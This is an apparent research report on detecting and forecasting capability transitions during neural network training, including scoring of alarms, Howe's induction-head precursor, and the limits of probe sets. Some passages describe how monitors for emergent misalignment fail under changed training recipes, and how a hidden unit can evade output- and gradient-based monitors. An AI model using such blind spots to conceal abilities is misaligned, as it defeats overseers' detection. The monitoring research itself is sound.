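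HMM states don't always match the phases that researchers recognise. In the original modular addition runs, a single state covered both the untrained network and the network that had memorised its training data. An HMM can also separate runs by a difference with no known effect on behaviour. In five runs of the language model BERT, the average weight at first fell in two and rose in three, but ended at about the same value in all five. The HMM assigned different states to the two paths, although the loss curves looked alike.

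Hu and colleagues also used the share of checkpoints a run spent in each state to predict, by linear regression, when it would reach the target accuracy. The regression explained 97.7% of the variation for modular addition, but only 9.4% for the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers. They note that this isn't a forecast, because the shares come from the whole run. If all the runs have the same length, a run that generalises late necessarily has more of its checkpoints in the states before generalisation, so part of the good fit may be simple arithmetic.

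The method also works on language models. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same text in four different orders and fitted one five-state HMM across the orders. The models went through a shared sequence of states, and the order of the text mainly changed how long they spent in each. But these phases are very broad. Elgaar and Amiri cite earlier work in which Pythia's first phase ends at about 20 billion tokens and the next at about 200 billion. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the induction transition took about 2.5 billion tokens.

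### The comparison

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares 53 measures, each a single number computed from a network's parameters, representations or outputs. The researchers fitted Gaussian HMMs to the measures' curves and assessed how well this recovered the phases of training. Modular addition suits this test because Nanda and colleagues' work on the finished circuit gives an independent way to date the training phases.

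The second task is a multilingual version of modular addition. The researchers control how much consecutive transitions overlap by setting each language's share of the training data. A language with less data presumably takes longer to learn, so more equal shares should bring the transitions closer together. A student project, *developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, similarly varied the ratio of modular addition to multiplication problems while tracking the learning coefficient.

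Recovery got worse for all 53 measures when the transitions overlapped. It also got worse for an HMM fitted directly to validation accuracy, which shows most plainly when a network has generalised. Prediction entropy, the LLC and the effective dimension of the representations (computed with principal component analysis) were the three measures most consistently among the best.

Prediction entropy measures how widely a network spreads probability across its possible answers. If the network gives answer $c$ a probability of $p_c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. With 113 possible answers, it is 4.73 when all are equally likely and close to 0 when one answer has nearly all the probability. Researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers, and it takes far less compute than the LLC. However, a network that gives a wrong answer 99% probability can have the same entropy as one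 that gives the right answer 99%. Like the loss, entropy also misses internal changes that have not yet affected the outputs.

The LLC's good result doesn't contradict Billa, who found no distinct change in it before a model learned a task. A curve can divide a run in the right places without changing ahead of a transition. The ranking is specific to the two tasks, which are both forms of modular addition. With 53 candidates, a few could do well partly by luck, although consistent results make this less likely.

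### When two transitions look like one

Overlap can hide a transition even in a curve without noise. Suppose a measure rises twice by the same amount, and each rise follows the logistic function $\sigma((t-c)/s)$, where $c$ is its centre and $s$ its time scale. A natural way to count the transitions is to count the peaks in the rate of change. Each rise contributes a bell-shaped bump,

$$\frac1s\,\sigma\Big(\frac{t-c}{s}\Big)\Big[1-\sigma\Big(\frac{t-c}{s}\Big)\Big].$$

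The sum of two such bumps has a dip between them only if each bump curves upwards at the midpoint. A bump starts to curve upwards at a distance of $s\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.317s$ from its centre, so the sum has two peaks only if the centres are more than about $2.63s$ apart.

A logistic rise takes about $4.39s$ to get from 10% to 90% of its height. If that takes 1,000 steps, two equal transitions less than 600 steps apart look like one. Unequal rises are harder to separate. When the second is a tenth the size of the first, it produces its own peak only if the centres are at least about $5.57s$ apart, or about 1,270 steps here.

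This could matter in a multilingual task, because the second language may reuse what the network built for the first. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition in two languages with no tokens in common, in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. The networks represented the two languages' answers in closely overlapping subspaces, but the same number pointed in unrelated directions in each language. If a network learned one language first and then reused its subspace for the other, its overall effective dimension might change much less while learning the second.

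An HMM has a further difficulty because it needs enough checkpoints in a state to estimate that state's average. For example, accuracy might be averaged over two equally common languages, with accuracy on each taking 1,000 steps to rise from 10% to 90%. If the centres of the two rises are 2,280 steps apart, average accuracy stays between 45% and 55% for about 1,280 steps. If they are 600 steps apart, it crosses that range in about 140 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the state in which the network has learned only one language shrinks from about 13 checkpoints to one or two.

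Transitions in language models probably overlap all the time, since the token losses that Wang and colleagues followed dropped at every stage of training.

### The measures or the HMM

The poor recovery could mean that the measures contain too little information about overlapping transitions, or that the HMM fails to extract that information. The researchers take the result for validation accuracy as a hint that their HMM-based method has limitations. Accuracy is a fairly sensitive measure of generalisation, so the poor recovery should not be attributed to the other 53 measures alone.

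The HMM may not be the only cause of that result. If accuracy is averaged over languages, two close transitions are already merged in the curve, and another method might do no better. Plotting accuracy separately for each language would keep them distinct. But a standard HMM is in only one state at a time, so it would still need a state for each combination of progress in the two languages. A factorial HMM, which tracks several hidden sequences in parallel, may suit this case better.

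A Gaussian HMM is also poorly suited to gradual change, because it assumes that a measure varies around a fixed average in each state. It may divide a long slope into several states even if nothing distinct happens during it. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On a parity task, their selection criterion gave 13 states for an HMM that used only the size of the weights, but 6 for one that used all 14 statistics.

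Applying another method to the same curves could separate the two explanations. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026), which concerns models that choose which examples people should label, fits connected straight lines and treats the points where the slope changes as possible transitions. If such a method found the overlapping transitions in a curve where the HMM missed them, the curve must have contained the information. If both methods failed, the question would remain open, and simulated curves with known transitions and adjustable noise would help because researchers could work out the best that any method could do on them.

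### A good rank is not a lead time

Fitting an HMM to a completed run detects transitions only in retrospect. The estimated averages and transition probabilities depend on the whole run, and the usual method for inferring the state at a checkpoint also uses later readings. *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention* (2026), which applies the method to brain recordings, describes such inference as non-causal. In the example with states A and B, someone following the run live would not favour B until the fifth reading, but the finished analysis dates the switch to the first. A high rank among the 53 measures is therefore not evidence that a measure gives any lead time.

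A measure could divide a run well but change too late to give warning. Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is different from the effective dimension of the representations. In one-layer transformers, accuracy on unseen examples reached 95% after 6,500 to 21,000 steps, and the effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps later. Networks that memorised without generalising compressed their weights far less, so the measure distinguishes the two outcomes well.

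An HMM could run live if researchers fitted it to earlier runs, froze it and inferred each new state using only the readings so far. It could detect when a network entered a familiar state, and the forks in Hu and colleagues' maps suggest that early states might help predict a delay. But a transition that never occurred in the earlier runs would have no state of its own, so the HMM would assign its checkpoints to whichever known states fitted least badly. Researchers could instead set an alarm for readings that are improbable in every known state, but a change in the learning rate might trigger it just as easily as a new ability.

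## Alarms scored as forecasts

To test whether a measure gives warning, researchers have to apply it to fresh training runs and count its timely, late and false alarms. Howe, who criticised the evidence for the spectral heat capacity because it lacked such a score, wrote a scoring protocol and used it to test two signals, one task-agnostic and one based on a known mechanism. The mechanism-based signal did far better.

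### Rules set before the run

In this protocol, the researcher first defines the event by an absolute level of behaviour, such as an advantage of 2 nats in predicting repeated text, reached at two evaluations in a row. A relative level, such as half of a run's own maximum, is a poor choice because the maximum is unknown until the run ends. Howe had planned to date transitions in the public Pythia models with a relative level, but a single outlier late in training spoiled the date for one of them.

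During a run, the forecaster uses only the readings so far and may raise one alarm. An alarm before the event is scored by its lead time, an alarm after it scores zero, and no alarm counts as a miss. Any alarm on a negative run is false. The researcher chooses the alarm threshold on one set of runs so that at most 5% of the negative runs have false alarms, then scores the forecaster on another set.

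Howe requires at least five negative runs in each set, having once fitted a meaningless threshold with only one. Five is still very few. With five runs, a threshold meets the 5% cap only if it raises no false alarms. A rule that goes off on 45% of negative runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none.

Some negative runs stopped before the capability appeared, so an alarm on one of them may have correctly predicted what would have happened with more training. A manufactured negative run avoids this ambiguity because the researcher changes the data or the architecture so that the capability can't form.

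Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) did this for addition modulo 97 in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They trained on half of the pairs, as usual, but always kept $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ together in either the training set or the validation set. With the same model, optimiser and amount of data, validation accuracy now stayed low in ten repetitions. The training loss still showed the sudden spikes that other researchers had linked to grokking, and the network still concentrated somewhat on a few Fourier frequencies. An alarm based on either sign could have gone off in a run that never generalised.

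A useful forecast also gives a range of dates. Howe uses split-conformal prediction, which makes forecasts for some calibration runs and uses one of the largest errors as the margin for new runs. With 15 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the standard method uses the largest error. The range then contains the event at least 90% of the time if the new runs resemble the calibration runs.

The last requirement is a blind test. The researcher fixes every threshold and margin, records them publicly along with what would count as failure (pre-registration), and only then trains new runs and scores them once.

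### Long leads without enough negative runs

Signals that have not gone through this process can appear to give enormous lead times. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same parameters, one takes a step on batch A and then on batch B, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the end points:

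$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula does not refer to any particular skill. The alarm goes off when $\mathcal D$ exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. On a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. In the slowest run, the alarm went off at step 3,000 and grokking occurred at step 115,000.

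Xu reports that the lead time grows as the 1.18th power of the time to grok, and takes this to mean that the signal is most useful in slow runs. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would show nearly the same scaling. Its lead time would grow with an exponent of about 1.2 between the fastest and slowest of these runs, which grokked at steps 1,700 and 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

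The count of false alarms is also unconvincing. Xu reports no false alarms in six control runs without weight decay, but the evidence given is that none of the runs grokked, which doesn't show whether the alarm went off. In similar controls on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the tenfold threshold that forms part of the alarm rule. Xu found that suppressing the gradient components associated with $\mathcal D$ delayed or prevented grokking. This suggests that these components play a part in grokking, but they could also be active in runs that never grok.

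Testing a signal only on systems that went through a transition can make it look better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed this with simulated animal populations living in constant conditions. Of 1,000 populations, 266 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of an approaching tipping point, although none was approaching. Someone who studied only the collapses would have counted these signs as successful warnings. Replicated experiments avoid this problem, as Boettiger and Hastings note, and small neural networks are easy to replicate.

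Even well-founded signals often produce false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports false-alarm rates of 49% and 55% for two methods set to catch 90% of transitions in simulated data.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) counted false alarms for a grokking signal. They recorded the log-probabilities of the correct answers to 100 training examples and fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these values changed over a short window. The alarm went off when the rule's error rose far above its baseline for that run. They tested several alarm thresholds on five new runs that grokked and twelve that didn't.

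| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen run that doesn't grok, so the signal ranked about 56 of the 60 possible pairs correctly. The AUROC can also be calculated as the area under a curve, and plotting the table's three rules and joining them with straight lines gives an area of only about 0.66. A likely reason for the gap is that ranking whole runs is easier than raising an alarm at the right time. On another set of random seeds, the middle rule caught no grokking runs and raised no false alarms.

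### A label-free signal that failed on new runs

Howe assembled 466 grokking runs of transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions such as holding the overall size of the weights fixed changed the time of generalisation by up to a factor of about 100. Because of this range, a signal can't succeed on the benchmark just by going off at a typical time.

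The label-free spectral probe failed a confirmation test on new runs, whose conditions Howe had written down beforehand. It had seemed to pass easily because its lead of 34,200 steps came from validation runs, but it was mostly detecting the intervention.

An alarm can appear to forecast a transition when it has only detected the effect of an intervention. Suppose that fixing the size of the weights changes the spectrum at step 1,000 and also delays generalisation until step 35,000. An alarm that detects the change in the weights is then scored as giving 34,000 steps of warning, though it would go off just as early in a run with fixed weights that never generalised. A researcher could expose the problem by including runs that receive the same intervention but never generalise.

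This result concerns one family of probes and doesn't rule out other task-agnostic signals. But the probe had already passed a round of validation, unlike most of the signals in earlier sections. On the arithmetic tasks, no signal of any kind stayed within the 5% cap on false alarms. Blocked runs on those tasks appeared to make more progress than successful runs did before they generalised.

### Fewer false alarms or a changed recipe

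On the digit task, Howe built a forecaster from several features, including the size of the weights. On new seeds it gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and it raised no alarms on structurally blocked runs. But when Howe trained it only on ordinary runs and then tested it on runs with interventions, the warning disappeared.

The features that prevented false alarms caused this failure. Suppose ordinary networks generalise only after their weight size falls below 30. Requiring a value below 30 before raising an alarm then removes many false alarms. But if a new training recipe holds the size at 40 and the network generalises anyway, the same requirement blocks every correct alarm. Howe's "content probe", used without weight size, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the interventions, but was prone to false alarms on negative runs that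 resembled successful ones.

Howe partly resolved this conflict by taking the acceptable range of weight sizes from earlier work on why these networks generalise, instead of fitting it to the ordinary runs. The combined rule kept a lead time of 12,400 steps under the interventions and missed no events. No such earlier work exists for a transition that nobody has specified.

Changing the training recipe causes similar trouble in larger models. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while training them on harmful advice and other narrow data. They tracked how the models' representations moved along seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and trained a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers. On new data sets, the monitor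 missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

The monitor's calibration data came from LoRA runs, which train only small matrices added to the network. On runs that updated all the weights, the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. The same kind of regression missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter model that was not in the calibration data, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration on that model.

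The monitor is also a nowcast, even though it has a named target. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misaligned behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test.

### Forecasting induction from its precursor

For language models, Howe studied induction heads and used the previous-token head, the first half of the mechanism, as the warning sign. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different random seeds, on an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and passages sometimes repeat. The models learned to copy repeated passages between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

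The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the times when copying appeared. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training steps it took for copying to appear.

A simple loss threshold achieved the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the threshold that worked best on these runs. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the runs, so an alarm that goes off while the loss is already collapsing can still score almost perfectly. Howe had planned to judge the signals by correlation alone, but admits that this was a mistake and now reports lead time as well.

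Howe then used 15 of the runs to calibrate a forecast range 300 steps wide, which contained the event in all 15 others. Without the precursor, a single range covering the event in all 30 runs would have needed to span 1,750 steps, about six times the width.

### Blind tests and a harder language

Howe then ran two blind tests of the rule, with every number fixed in advance. One used a wider network and rarer repetition, and the predicted range contained the event in 10 of 10 runs. The other used a new language of the same type, and the range contained the event in 9 of 10. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three negative runs.

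Halving the learning rate, however, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Copying would then appear about 2,200 steps after the alarm, far outside the predicted 825 to 1,125. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm tended to come about 84% of the way from the start of training to the event, whatever the settings. The revised rule predicts the event at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. It was right in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate.

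The revised rule is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,400, it gives a range of 1,350 steps instead of 300, from about step 5,990 to step 7,340. In the original 30 runs, it would have done little better than giving every run the same range.

Howe also tried to make the alarm fail. In the first language, ten runs without any repetition had raised no false alarms, because a previous-token head was of no use there. Howe had expected the head to form anyway. Howe then designed a language in which the token before the current one also helps to predict the next, so previous-token heads are useful even if nothing repeats. Ten runs in this language could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all of them, between steps 650 and 4,400.

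Howe fixed this by requiring two signs at the same evaluation, a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying, a combination chosen before the experiment. Either sign alone could mislead, since the early improvement in copying also gave temporary false alarms in two of ten runs. Together they raised no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in either language, put all ten successful runs in the harder language in the right order, and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

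This combined signal depends on the named skill even more than the original did, because one half requires knowing the mechanism and the other requires a test for copying. Someone with neither could not have known that the alarm needed repair or repaired it this way.

### How far the evidence reaches

These results come from one author's preprint about one capability in small models. The pre-registration consists of dated entries in Howe's own public code repository, not an outside registry, so readers have to trust that the dates are genuine and the record is complete. It is reassuring that the preprint discloses the discarded label-free probe, the broken fixed gap and several wrong predictions.

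The public models offer only limited support. The previous-token head appeared before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned to copy after roughly 2.1 billion tokens. Their timing varies too little to test whether the precursor forecasts when an individual run will learn to copy.

The claim of zero false alarms rests on 33 manufactured negative runs. If the true false-alarm rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none in 33 independent runs is $(1-q)^{33}$. This equals 5% when

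$$q=1-0.05^{1/33}\approx 0.087.$$

Zero false alarms in 33 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8.7%. The bound holds only if the runs resemble the ones a developer would monitor, but they mix several settings, and five used one-layer networks that cannot form ordinary induction heads. Only ten runs came from the harder language, and zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 negative runs with no false alarms.

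### When real transitions are rare

When transitions are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 checks during training, and a transition is approaching in five of them. The monitor catches four of the five and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 10 false alarms on the other 995 checks, so only 4 of its roughly 14 alarms, or about 29%, are real.

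Test sets often contain so many positive cases that they obscure how many alarms would be false if dangerous checkpoints were rare. In Nghiem and colleagues' main test, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the monitor's 218 alarms were correct. If only five in 1,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 20 false alarms and 5 correct ones.

A rate can apply to each check or to a whole run, and Howe's rates are per run. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check is almost certain to raise at least one false alarm in a run with 1,000 independent checks. Keeping the chance for the whole run below 5% would require a rate of about 0.005% per check. Successive checks are usually correlated, which relaxes this requirement, but watching several signals at once makes it stricter.

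Ten false alarms may be acceptable if they are quick to check. A developer who receives an alarm for induction can run a copying test in minutes. After an alarm for an unknown transition, the developer has no particular test to run and has to search for whatever changed.

### No certified negatives for an unknown event

These calculations assume that someone can tell a false alarm from a true one. For induction, Howe could remove repetition from the data and confirm that the model never learned to copy. If the event is "some new capability", that run is no longer a negative case, because the model still learned which tokens follow which, and perhaps other things that Howe did not test. Setting the learning rate to zero guarantees that a network learns nothing, but its weights then never change, so almost any signal would pass the test.

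An alarm with no known cause is ambiguous. Counting it as false would penalise a signal for detecting something researchers had not yet noticed, such as the "spacing fin" in plots of susceptibilities, but counting it as true would make the signal impossible to refute. One option is to report a range. If investigators can explain only 4 of 14 alarms, between 29% and 100% of the alarms were real.

Researchers could also define the event by its effect, without naming a skill. For example, they could count a transition whenever the loss on each of at least 100 out of 100,000 held-out tokens falls by 1 nat within 500 steps. Stretches of training without such a change would serve as negatives, and any alarms in them could be counted as false. The definition would cover only changes visible on those tokens, and suitable negatives might be scarce, since the losses of individual tokens drop throughout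 training.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves have a similar problem, because they cannot shield their detectors from real signals to measure noise alone. *The optimal search for an astrophysical gravitational-wave background* (2017) explains that they instead shift one detector's data in time relative to another's, by more than the time a wave takes to travel between the sites. Any events that still coincide must do so by chance, and how often this happens gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

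A similar method might help estimate how many alarms from correlated losses are accidental. Shifting each example's loss record by a different number of steps would preserve its fluctuations but destroy any joint movement, so any remaining alarms would be accidental. Researchers would first have to remove the downward trend in the losses, because it would keep the shifted records correlated. Real transitions would also remain in the shifted data and could inflate the estimate. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) describes this problem in physics, where a real signal in one detector can line up with noise in another, raise the estimated background and cause the search to miss some signals.

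### Planted skills

The same field can test whether a search would notice a real signal. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a "blind injection challenge" in which a small number of simulated signals, possibly zero, were injected into the detectors without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts learned only after the search whether there had been any.

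For neural networks, one team could add material that teaches an invented skill, such as decoding a made-up cipher, to the training data of some runs and not others. A second team would monitor all the runs without knowing which contained the material or what the skill was. The first team could use its own test for the skill to date the transition, then count misses and calculate lead times exactly.

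Comparing the two groups would also deal with part of the problem of negatives. Suppose the monitor goes off during the 2,000 steps before the planted transition in 80% of the runs with the cipher, and during the same steps in 50% of the runs without it. If the other causes of alarms are equally common in both groups and act independently of the cipher, the monitor detects the cipher in a fraction $d$ of runs, where

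$$0.8=1-(1-0.5)(1-d),$$

so $d$ is 0.6. This works without deciding whether the alarms in the 50% were false. Those alarms would remain unexplained, though, and a developer would still have to investigate them.

Planted skills may be easier to detect than natural ones, which share data and mechanisms with many other skills. An invented cipher, for example, has its own vocabulary and a sharp boundary. The planting team would therefore need to vary how common each skill is and how much it overlaps with ordinary text. Some skills should also resemble Howe's harder language, in which the network builds a familiar precursor for an unrelated reason.

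Such a test can also find faults outside the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that one planted signal arrived while the ground was vibrating strongly at one detector. A data-quality rule had excluded that period, so the signal was missing from the first list of events. A training monitor that ignores readings after a loss spike or a change in learning rate could miss a transition in the same way.

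## Abilities that no probe set covers

A planted cipher can test a training monitor only if the monitor measures something that changes when the network learns the cipher. If the monitor records losses only on ordinary text that contains nothing in cipher, the network could learn to decode the cipher perfectly while every recorded loss stayed the same. A probe set can miss a natural ability in the same way, and no alarm rule can then detect it.

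### Two runs with the same probe outputs

Let $P$ be the probe set and $f_{\theta_s}(x)$ the network's output on input $x$ at checkpoint $s$. Any signal computed only from these outputs has the form

$$S_t = F\big(\{f_{\theta_s}(x) : x \in P,\ s \le t\}\big).$$

If two runs give the same outputs on every probe input at every checkpoint, $S_t$ is the same in both, whatever the function $F$. If one run learns the cipher and the other doesn't, the alarm still goes off in both or in neither, so it is wrong for one of them. More frequent checkpoints or a better clustering method would not change this.

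Two networks can give the same output on every probe input and still differ on enciphered text. One example is a network and a copy of it with an extra hidden unit that adds $v\max(0,\,u\cdot h-b)$ to the output, where $h$ is the vector that reaches the unit. If $u\cdot h$ is below $b$ for every probe input but above $b$ for enciphered text, the unit adds exactly zero on the probes and can still change the output on the enciphered text.

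In real training, learning one thing usually changes other outputs slightly, so exact agreement is an extreme case. The limit relaxes gradually as the records diverge. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the probe records of runs that acquire the ability and those of runs that don't. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce the same distribution of records, and 1 if their records never overlap. For any alarm rule,

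$$\text{share of transitions caught} \le \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, an alarm that goes off in 5% of runs without the ability goes off in at most 10% of runs with it.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. They cite earlier work in which a network trained with the cheese always in the top-left corner learned to head for the corner, and kept doing so when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese is in the corner, a network that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner can make identical moves. A probe set can tell them apart only if someone thinks to include a level with the cheese somewhere else.

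Hennick and Corlouer, whose covariance method uses only losses on a probe set, accept this limit. They argue that it applies to every method of detecting transitions that people can interpret. They compare it to quantum chemistry, where a calculation with an unsuitable set of basis functions can completely miss a chemical bond breaking. They think a small random probe set is enough for the simple data in most experiments but not for larger models.

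### What weights and gradients add

Some signals use more than the network's outputs, so they can differ between two runs even if all the probe outputs agree.

| What the signal uses | Examples | Can it change while every probe output stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the probe set | Token losses, prediction entropy, covariance of losses | No |
| Representations of the probe inputs | Effective dimension, crosscoder features | Yes, if later layers ignore the change |
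| Gradients or curvature of the probe loss | LLC, susceptibilities, POLCA | Yes, if the outputs now respond differently to small changes in the weights |
| Weights, or gradients on the training data | Size of the weights, weight movement, gradient norm | Yes, if training changes the weights at all |

But representations and probe gradients would still not reveal the hidden unit described above. The unit is inactive on every probe input, so it adds nothing to the representations in later layers. Small changes to $u$, $v$ or $b$ also leave the probe loss unchanged, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. In an LLC estimated on the probe loss, these parameters would count as having no effect, just as if the unit had learned nothing.

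Only the signals in the last row would register the unit, because the training data includes the enciphered text. However, they also respond to changes that don't affect behaviour. Swapping two hidden neurons and all their connections changes the weights a lot, but the network still computes the same function. In a milder case, Elliott and colleagues found that the LLC estimate drifted downwards after their networks had settled on a final policy, even though the policy hardly changed.

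Even a real change in the weights doesn't show which inputs it affects. A researcher could run the checkpoints from before and after the change on more text and look for the largest differences, but would again have to choose the text.

### How many tokens a rare ability needs

Random sampling avoids having to guess which text matters, but it works poorly for rare abilities. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000, and the probe set contains 1,000 tokens drawn independently. The probability that it includes at least one affected token is

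$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A covariance signal needs at least two affected tokens, because it measures how the losses on different tokens change together. The probability of having at least two is about 0.5%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 47,000 tokens.

Two affected tokens are also far too few to stand out from noise. Suppose the probe set has $N$ tokens, all losses have unit variance, and the $k$ affected ones have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, while the rest are independent. With $W$ independent readings, random-matrix theory says that the leading eigenvalue separates from the noise only if

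$$(k-1)\rho > \sqrt{N/W}.$$

With 47,000 tokens and 100 readings, the right-hand side is about 22, but the probe set contains only about five affected tokens. Even if their losses were perfectly correlated, the probe set would need about a million tokens, of which 100 would be affected. At a correlation of 0.5, it would need about four million. Real losses are also correlated for other reasons, which makes the task harder.

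A researcher could improve the odds without naming a skill by sampling tokens that the model predicts badly. If all the affected tokens are among the 5% with the highest loss, one in 500 tokens from that group is affected, and a sample of 1,000 of them has about a 59% chance of including at least two affected tokens. But many high-loss tokens, such as the digits of a stranger's telephone number, are unpredictable and will never improve.

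The training data covers many more abilities than a probe set does. When a model trains on each text only once, the loss before each update is measured on text it hasn't yet trained on. Every ability that training text can exercise eventually affects those losses. But each token appears only once, so there is no history of its loss to cluster or correlate. Someone would have to group similar tokens first, and averaging over an unsuitable group could hide the ability's effect.

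### Learning about one skill from others

A probe set might still help forecast abilities it doesn't cover if the abilities it does cover are informative about them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones that chain simple operations together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING" by forming the gerund and then capitalising it.

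They first compared the order in which open language models from four families, including Pythia and OLMo, learned the tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 when they counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy, but the correlation fell to about 0.5 when they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead. Models usually learned a composite task no earlier than its components, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned at least one component after the composite. Learning the components is therefore only a rough sign that a model will soon learn to combine them.

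Liu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the learning curve of a composite task without using its own scores. They gave every task a vector, the average internal state of the model just before it answers correctly. For a held-out task $c$, they estimated accuracy at step $t$ from the accuracy $a_j(t)$ on the other tasks:

$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(t).$$

The weights $w_j$ depend on how similar the task vectors are. The average $R^2$ over 26 composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across nine models. The best result was 0.99, for translating French into English capitals, while translating English into French capitals reached 0.51.

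This is good evidence that related skills develop in related ways, but $R^2$ makes the reconstructions look more accurate than they are. Liu and colleagues calculate it as a squared correlation, which doesn't measure whether the estimated curve has the right height. If accuracy rises from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.2 to 0.4, $R^2$ is a perfect 1, although the final estimate is half the true value. The average errors in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues estimated accuracy from the simple tasks alone, $R^2$ for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 points.

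The method also can't serve as an early warning in its present form, because it uses scores on the other tasks at step $t$ to estimate accuracy at that same step, and its task vector requires prompts that the model already answers correctly. Liu and colleagues also dropped tasks whose curves were nearly flat, mostly word-reversal tasks that models usually failed throughout training. Without those tasks, the study can't show whether the method predicts skills that never arrive.

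More fundamentally, a held-out task can't have a vector until someone names it and writes prompts for it. The results suggest that many candidates could be named at once by pairing the 53 simple tasks, which gives 2,756 ordered pairs. A program could then write prompts for the pairs that make sense. This could cover combinations nobody had thought to test, but only combinations of operations already on the list.

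Other forecasting methods also need a target specified in advance. Barez and colleagues describe how Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much sooner the ability appeared, and used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. Jones and colleagues used the most dangerous responses in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers across up to 1,000 times as many queries. Their method reduces the sampling problem only for behaviours that someone can recognise and is looking for.

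### Rewards that stay at zero

Most of the signals in this report come from studies of networks that learned to predict a given answer. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a whole answer and receives a reward for it. In this setting, there may be no single correct next token, and the text the model learns from changes as the model changes.

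Abrupt gains occur here as well. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden jumps on coding tasks in models from two families, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. It measured the share of programs that passed every test, and all-or-nothing scores like this can make gradual progress look sudden. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for such plateaus in tasks with many steps. Until the model can get every step right, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it little. Meanwhile, training on shorter tasks keeps improving the features the model needs for longer ones, even after rewards on the shorter tasks have stopped rising.

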